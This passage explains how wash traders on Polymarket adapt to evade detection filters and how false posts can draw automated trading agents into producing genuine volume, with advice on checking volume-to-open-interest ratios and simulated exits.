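Wash traders on Polymarket have already changed their methods. Of the false volume that Sirolly and colleagues found by searching for simple patterns, most came from pairs of wallets until January 2025 and from larger clusters after that. One group of 514 wallets mixed genuine trades with its wash trades, kept a few shares when it closed its positions, and sometimes held shares until the event was decided. The study's main detection method still flagged 94% of the trading within this group, but other groups may have been better at avoiding detection.

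A fall in detected wash trading, like the one on Polymarket in the summer of 2025, is hard to interpret. Sirolly and colleagues suggest that Polymarket may have taken effective action, or that wash traders may have stopped closing their positions or begun to trade with outsiders.

In the hypothetical market with 25% false volume, suppose forgers adapt until the filter catches only 40% of their trades. The false share of the volume that passes the filter rises from 6.6% to 17%, but the market looks cleaner because the flagged share of all volume falls from about 24% to 14%. An agent shouldn't place larger orders just because a detector finds less wash trading. It should first check whether other measures, such as the ratio of volume to open interest, have also returned to normal.

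Forgers can also get others to produce the volume. Wang and Saxena point out that if one false post misleads many agents, their purchases create real volume that is hard to identify as manipulation. A forger's first trades could have the same effect by attracting agents whose purchases then attract more agents. A filter that removed every wash trade would still count those purchases, because they are genuine.

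A simulated exit could still reveal the danger, but only if s includes more than the creator's tokens. Agents that bought for the same reason may all try to sell at the same time, so s should include their tokens too.
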